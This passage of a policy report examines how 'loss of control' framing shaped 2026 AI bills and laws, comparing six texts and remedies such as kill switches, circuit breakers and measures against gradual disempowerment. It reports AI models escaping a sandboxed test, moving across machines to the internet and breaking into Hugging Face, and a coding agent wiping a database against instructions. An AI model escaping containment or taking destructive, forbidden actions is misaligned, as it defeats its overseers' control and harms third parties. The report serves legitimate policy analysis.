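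By 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) was reporting on two proposals in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act and a separate bipartisan bill on security audits. Because the bills appeared so quickly, they were probably already being prepared, and the incident may have affected their timing more than their contents.

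Two other members of Congress, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing on how the models had got past its safeguards and why the company had not noticed sooner. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked for the logs, and his office later published a letter calling the company's reply insufficient. By September, a Republican-led Senate subcommittee was also investigating, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

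These demands were fairly specific. Kahn and Forlini quote Casar calling for independent safety tests, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. The first two follow almost directly from the incident, because the models had escaped during a company's own test and Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did. This supports the argument that a concrete event helps lawmakers see who should do what. However, this event was real, and an imagined one might not have had the same effect.

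The executive branch had started to change its approach earlier. Kahn and Forlini trace the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that was very good at finding software flaws. In June President Trump, whose administration had favoured a hands-off approach, invited companies to submit their models for voluntary government testing before release. He was also responding to something an AI system could demonstrably do, but the main fear was of hackers using the system, not of people losing control of it.

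### The September warnings

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He gave up his Anthropic shares to leave. According to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Current employees, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him.

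Dozens of members of Congress then called for action. According to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from staff at the two companies, and included lawmakers who had said little about AI. Democrats led the calls, but a few Republicans joined them, including Ted Cruz, who chairs an important Senate committee and said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks.

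Coxon's post gave a deadline but didn't describe how AI would kill anyone or what a government should do to prevent it, so it wasn't a scenario. People probably paid attention because of who he was and what he had given up, which fits García Martínez's experience with lists of experts. The earlier Hugging Face incident may also have made such warnings harder to dismiss as science fiction. One cannot isolate the effect of the post, because Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for companies to slow down four days after the post, and an election was approaching.

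The responses to Coxon varied more widely than those to the break-in:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, promoted the kill-switch bill he had already written with a Republican.
- Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI with members from both parties.
- Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted Congress to hold a special session.
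- Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's Republican co-author, called for caution and said that AI needed to flourish.

A warning of extinction conveys urgency without specifying what lawmakers should do, so one would expect their proposals to vary, as they do. Lawmakers would have disagreed about some of this anyway because their politics differ.

Not everyone was persuaded that it was urgent. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually damage their credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save their staff from studying the subject. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that a campaign can attract dozens of new allies while convincing other lawmakers that its members are not worth listening to. Counts of supporters leave out those other lawmakers,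 who are unlikely to announce themselves.

The leaders who controlled the House timetable did very little. With four working days left before members went home to campaign, Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a narrow bill on data centres. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) quotes Johnson arguing that emergency regulation would lose the race with China, and Trump writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Neither argument depends on whether the risk is called "loss of control". A better scenario might not have changed Johnson's mind, because he was worried about losing to China.

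The Senate did not get much further. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills in mid-September, none with a timetable for a vote. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by the end of the month it was unclear whether negotiators from the two parties would even introduce a joint bill before the election.

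### Where things stood in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee. Members had agreed on some smaller steps. For example, Moran and two Democrats were setting up a House caucus on AI safety, which can organise support for bills.

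The next Congress may do more, because Democrats will control both chambers from January. In a letter published on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper told the two contenders to lead the Senate's Democrats that Congress was acting too slowly (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He named AI safety as one of three priorities, alongside affordability and accountability. He also suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, to stop them from advancing "beyond our ability to control them". He thus raised the fear of losing control in the contest to lead the incoming majority, but as one proposal in a letter that also covered jobs, energy bills and data centres' water use.

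The election results are similarly hard to interpret. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) point out in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that more than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is a big change from the previous summer, when the public ranked AI well below other problems. But the question combined two subjects, so someone angry about a data centre's effect on her electricity bill would have given the same answer as someone afraid of extinction.

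If Congress passes a safety law in 2027, campaigners will probably credit the warnings of 2026. They may be right, but a new majority, public anger about data centres or a real break-in could also explain the law. Its contents would suggest that loss of control scenarios had shaped policy if they included a rule on shutting down rogue systems, rather than one on electricity prices.

### How a trial could help

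Randomised briefings would answer some of these questions much better than the existing evidence does. Groups such as ControlAI already contact lawmakers they have never met and give each a similar talk. They could randomly assign each lawmaker to hear about either the Hugging Face incident or an imagined scenario with the same amount of detail. Half of the lawmakers in each group would hear the problem called "loss of control" and half would hear it called "misalignment". The trial would test whether a real incident persuades lawmakers more than an imagined one, and whether the name matters.

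The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose the real incident persuaded 48 per cent of lawmakers to sign a statement and the imagined one persuaded 33 per cent, about the same gap as between ControlAI's later and earlier results. Researchers would need about 165 lawmakers in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting that difference. That is 330 meetings, twice as many as ControlAI held in Britain in 16 months, but several groups working in different countries could manage it. The same meetings could also detect an equally large effect of the name with the same probability, as long as the two effects didn't depend on each other.

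Signatures alone would be a poor measure, because signing takes little effort. The researchers could also count the parliamentary questions each lawmaker asked and the bills they sponsored over the following year. They could ask each lawmaker to divide an imaginary budget between testing AI models and, say, keeping enough trained staff to run public services without AI. If those who heard "loss of control" gave noticeably less to staffing than the others did, critics would finally have direct evidence that the phrase narrows what officials fund.

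A trial like this could not show whether briefings change the law, because that depends on leaders and majorities, which researchers cannot assign at random. Answering that question would require tracing how particular clauses got into particular bills. The kill-switch and audit bills would be a good place to start, because comparing them with drafts from before July 2026 would show how much the Hugging Face incident changed them.

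## Whether laws and safeguards written for loss of control reach gradual failures

Lawmakers have already written "loss of control" into laws and bills. This section compares six texts to see whether their wording covers slow failures as well as sudden ones. Two are laws passed in California and Illinois, and one is the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI companies. The other three are proposals, two in the US Congress and one in the British Parliament.

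### How the six texts define the problem

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The wording in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from an online archive of AI laws, requires developers of the largest models to tell the state's emergency office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Four kinds of event count:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
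- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
- "Loss of control" of a model causes death or injury. The law doesn't define the phrase.
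- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies these four kinds of event almost word for word. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and, from 2028, requires the biggest developers to hire independent auditors every year. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

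The European Commission published the EU's code in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code defines loss of control as the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible sources of this risk, including misalignment, deception and power-seeking, but the definition doesn't depend on any particular one.

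The broadest American definition is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced on the day California's law was enacted. Its seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario" include an AI system behaving contrary to its instructions, operating beyond its intended scope, or pursuing goals other than those its designers or operators intended. Six of the seven require no harm, so a chatbot that answered in English after its operator told it to use French would count. Under the bill, companies could not deploy an advanced system without joining a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A bill tracker, wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists no action since the Senate sent the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced.

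The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include loss-of-control scenarios, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. They also include interference with a shutdown, hiding from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million. None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu said in CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that the act had to pass before the end of 2026. It hadn't passed by early December, and it will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless somebody reintroduces it.

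In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) proposed giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. The trigger would be an emergency in which AI causes or contributes to a failure or breach of important computer systems that poses a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life. This trigger doesn't mention loss of control and applies whether or not the AI acted autonomously. MPs debated the amendment on 16 June 2026. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government rejected the idea in September because the same systems would still be available or under development abroad.

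### Four cases

The table applies each definition to four cases. The first is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. The second is the coding agent that wiped a database against instructions. The third is an agency, like the one that pays housing benefit, that cannot work without its AI tools, although they obey every order. The fourth is an economy in which people have lost their influence, although every AI system does what its owner asks. The answers do not take into account rules about which companies and models each text covers.

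| Text | Hugging Face incident | Wiped database | Dependent agency | People lose influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not | No | No | No |
| EU code | Probably | Yes, as Stix and colleagues read it | Arguably | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Not as loss of control |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear | Perhaps | No | No |
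| Amendment NC12 | Probably not | No | Only if the AI fails | No |

The two "arguably" answers for the agency depend on how the texts are drafted. The EU's definition includes the ability to modify a model, and the agency cannot modify its tools without spending four years and a great deal of money. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a lawyer could point out that the tools still target fraud while their operators now intend something else. It seems unlikely that anybody wrote either text with such an agency in mind. Including the size rules would probably change both answers to "no", since software that sorts benefit applications is seldom among the world's largest models.

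The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to covering the last case, though not as loss of control. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control and, separately, "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Two senators worried about loss of control therefore also noticed gradual harms, which counts against the claim that the phrase keeps people from noticing them. But they evidently didn't think the phrase already covered such harms. It is also hard to see how their programme would detect these harms, because it would test one AI system at a time and every system in the last case would pass.

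The Kill Switch Act appears to exempt the Hugging Face incident, because the models were taking a test and the bill exempts structured testing. This is surprising, since Reuters quoted Lieu presenting the bill as a response to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". One could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, since the bill's definition of red-teaming requires one. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI did, so Lieu and Moran probably wrote the exemption before they had heard of the incident.

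### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI did not have to report the incident to the state, according to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an article from KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster. The article's reasons are that the incident didn't kill or injure anybody or do catastrophic damage, and that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

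The statute supports the first reason much better than the second. The exclusion appears only in the provision about deception, and it covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so if the models had lied to its staff to get out, the exclusion would arguably not have applied.

It is less clear that the models deceived anyone. They found a flaw in an internal service that fetched software, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, which they could do without lying to anyone. The state would also have had to show that the escape demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. That is at least arguable, since an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the routes to catastrophe the law names.

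Removing the exclusion would therefore have changed little, and the required level of harm matters more. If the models had instead broken into a hospital and its managers had cancelled a day's operations, but no patient had been harmed, the developer would probably still not have had to report the incident. The hospital and its patients would nonetheless have had good reason to want an investigation.

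The state may have learned of the incident another way. The biggest developers must regularly send it a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The public cannot see these summaries. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but doesn't regard the work as finished.

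The law excludes gradual failures with the words "arising from a single incident". If software wrongly refused benefits to 100,000 families over ten years and cost them $3 billion, the total would be three times the law's threshold for property damage. But it would come from 100,000 separate decisions, none of them an emergency. The threshold would have to be lowered much further to cover this case than to cover the Hugging Face incident.

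### Escalation and circuit breakers

How loss of control is defined matters less if the remedies would also work on gradual failures. Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework is the most detailed attempt to match remedies to kinds of loss of control. It divides recoverable incidents into adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which nobody intends the loss. Accidental incidents may happen because AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, because the systems start to coordinate in ways nobody planned, or because people come to depend on them too much, as in gradual disempowerment.

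Gruetzemacher recommends escalation against a hostile AI. Officials take increasingly severe steps, each needing approval from a higher level, and keep each one in place until they have checked that the threat is gone. For accidents the framework recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. The measures depend on how serious the incident is:

| Class | Escalation against a hostile AI | Circuit breakers for accidents |
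|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the system | Automatic kill switches, points at which a person must approve |
| 1 | Shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Turning off power and factories despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

The distinction makes sense for the first two kinds of accident. Two trading programs that drive each other's prices down will stop if something disconnects them, and neither will work around the disconnection. Nuclear plants and stock exchanges have long used devices that disconnect systems in this way, so Gruetzemacher expects them to meet little political resistance.

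Circuit breakers are poorly suited to gradual disempowerment. According to the framework itself, they are meant for systems that move too fast or whose parts depend on each other too tightly. In the gradual case, which it calls "slow capture", people lose control over years as their skills and oversight wither. American stock exchanges halt trading if prices drop 7 per cent in a day, but a market that lost 1 per cent a month would fall by 70 per cent in ten years without triggering a halt. Resetting is also harder, because traders can return to a working market after a pause of a few minutes, but a country that no longer has engineers to run its grid would still lack them after pausing the grid software.

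A circuit breaker for slow capture would have to respond to dependence on automation. It could, for example, forbid further staff cuts once a company needed more than a week to return its part of the grid to manual operation. This would stop further automation but leave existing automated systems running. Among Gruetzemacher's measures, mandatory approval by a person comes closest to this because it keeps somebody involved in the work, although a person who approves 400 decisions an hour will learn very little from them.

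### Switching off something people need

Four of the six texts deal mainly with reports and tests. The other two, the Kill Switch Act and NC12, would create powers to shut systems down, but such powers become less useful as people depend more on those systems.

Suppose a fault in the grid's AI creates a 10 per cent chance of a disaster costing $500 billion, and each day without power costs $1 billion. Leaving the AI on has an expected cost of $50 billion, so a minister should order a shutdown if engineers can restore supply in less than 50 days. In the first year after automation, restoring supply might take one day. Ten years later it might take six months and cost about $180 billion, so the minister should leave the AI on, even though the law would be unchanged.

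Gruetzemacher recognises this problem. The framework recommends investing in food supplies, medicines and spare power capacity beforehand, so that a shutdown does less harm and officials are more willing to order one. These investments would help against a hostile AI, and would also make a country less dependent on AI that obeys it.

The Kill Switch Act only lightly addresses the problem. It would make the Secretary consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the AI. An earlier version would keep a hospital running if only the new one were faulty, but the hospital would depend on AI as much as before. The duty would also fall on the AI company, which doesn't control how many nurses the hospital trains to work without AI.

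NC12 would require regular emergency exercises to check that a data centre can receive and carry out a shutdown order. A data centre could pass by switching everything off within ten minutes, even if every hospital that relied on it then came to a halt.

One country's power to switch off AI can also be a danger to another. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. Four days later, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, cited the episode as showing that a foreign decision could derail British public services. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports a similar objection to a version of the shutdown power that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones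 proposed in the House of Lords, namely that Britain would still rely on foreign technology.

In the economy where people have lost their influence, switching off AI might restore some of it, because companies and governments would need people again. But both proposals give a minister the power to order the shutdown. If the government no longer needs its citizens, it has little reason to make itself depend on them again.

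### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues recommend remedies that don't depend on an emergency. They fall into four groups:

- **Measuring influence.** Statisticians could estimate AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. Researchers could also track how much of the culture people consume comes from AI, and how large a part AI plays in making laws and enforcing them.
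- **Limiting AI's influence.** Governments could reserve some critical decisions for people, restrict AI systems from owning assets, and tax the revenue that AI generates to support people and keep them involved in important kinds of work.
- **Strengthening people's influence.** Examples include faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws and official processes that people can still understand, and AI delegates that argue faithfully for the person they represent.
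- **Aligning whole societies.** Researchers would study how to keep a system made up of many people, institutions and AIs serving human interests, which is a different problem from aligning one AI.

None of this would have kept OpenAI's models inside their test or prevented the database from being wiped, and a kill switch would not help voters whose taxes the government no longer needs. A government worried about both kinds of failure would therefore need both sets of remedies, which overlap mainly where a rule keeps people in charge of particular decisions.

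Some of the proposals are less ready for use than the shutdown powers. AI's share of the economy would be hard to separate from the share of the computers it runs on, and might not be a good guide to who makes the decisions. A country that gets 60 per cent of its output from AI could still have a strong parliament, while one that gets 10 per cent could let AI run the police. Kulveit and colleagues also accept that limits on AI have drawbacks, so countries will be tempted to drop them if their rivals don't adopt them.

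Their demand for measurement is the easiest to defend, because governments know little even about simpler kinds of dependence. Onwurah had asked written questions for seven years about how much British departments rely on Amazon and Microsoft for cloud computing, and told the Commons that nobody in government tracks it. In the same debate, the chair of Parliament's national security committee proposed an amendment to limit how many customers in one sector a single technology provider could serve, so that one failure couldn't stop the whole sector. The amendment would directly limit a form of dependence without mentioning AI or loss of control.

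### Whether narrow rules could grow

Defenders' best reply is that rules written for sudden failures also slow gradual ones, and that lawmakers can widen them later. A hospital that rehearses a shutdown learns which jobs nobody can do any more. If it follows Apollo's advice and gives an AI system only the permissions the system needs, its staff keep making some decisions themselves. An office that collects incident reports has experts and legal powers that a government could later use on a new problem. Lieu makes the related point that the June order against Anthropic was a "blunt trade instrument" with no graduated options, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure".

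The first half of the reply is partly right. Permission limits probably slow dependence, because people still do the work that a hospital doesn't permit the AI to do. Shutdown drills help only if they include the people who use the AI. A drill in which hospitals had to treat patients for a day without it would show managers what they had lost and give staff some practice. NC12's drills would do neither. Incident reports will help least as long as only death, injury or enormous damage counts as an incident.

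The second half is a prediction, and the laws give some evidence about it. Several provide for officials to update definitions, but mostly those that determine who must comply. California's technology department must review the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not "critical safety incident". The Kill Switch Act has a similar yearly update for the companies and technology it covers, but none for loss-of-control scenarios. Illinois is more flexible because its emergency agency can recommend any change to the act in a yearly report starting in 2029.

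A law can also become stricter without becoming broader. Illinois legislators worked from California's text and required faster reports and independent audits, but they kept the same four kinds of incident. They finished before the Hugging Face incident became public, so legislators who start now might choose differently.

The defenders have more reason for encouragement in Britain. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was considering how the cyber security bill could better protect people from "AI cyber and loss of control risks". The statement mentions ways to identify and report near misses, and to reduce AI-driven risk across organisations. An incident can be a near miss without harming anyone, so a British rule of this kind could have covered one like that at Hugging Face.

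A week later the government proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it would help officials find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, and that regulations would set out the details after consultation. Leaving the details to regulations would allow the rules to be widened without another act of Parliament. But a power vague enough to cover unforeseen problems is also easier to misuse. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

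So far, rules have expanded from covering large disasters towards covering near misses, which are still sudden events caused by an AI's actions. No government has yet extended such a rule to an organisation that can no longer manage without AI. Most of these texts are less than 18 months old, so it is too early to conclude that no government will.

### Records that would show it

Over the next few years, several public documents should show whether defenders are right that the rules will widen:

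- **California's incident report.** From January 2027 the emergency office must publish yearly anonymised information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the first reports contain almost nothing while newspapers keep describing escapes and break-ins, the threshold is too high even for sudden failures.
- **Britain's regulations.** Their definition of an AI incident will matter more than the clause that permits them. They might require a water company to report that an AI outage had left it unable to operate, or only that an AI had attacked it.
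- **The Illinois recommendations.** From 2029 these could propose adding new kinds of incident, or only new kinds of company.
- **Answers to questions like Onwurah's.** A government that cannot list the services it would lose if one AI supplier failed has not begun to measure dependence.

Finding out whether the rules slow dependence on AI would require records that nobody yet has to keep. The most useful would be the results of drills in which organisations work without AI. Suppose a group of hospitals takes two days to restore normal treatment in a 2028 drill and nine days in a 2031 drill. Even if every shutdown order had reached its data centre on time and no AI had disobeyed anyone, the hospitals would be much closer to the point where nobody dares to order a shutdown. Staff lists and training budgets could give an earlier warning, because a hospital usually stops training people for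 a job some years before the last person who can do it retires.
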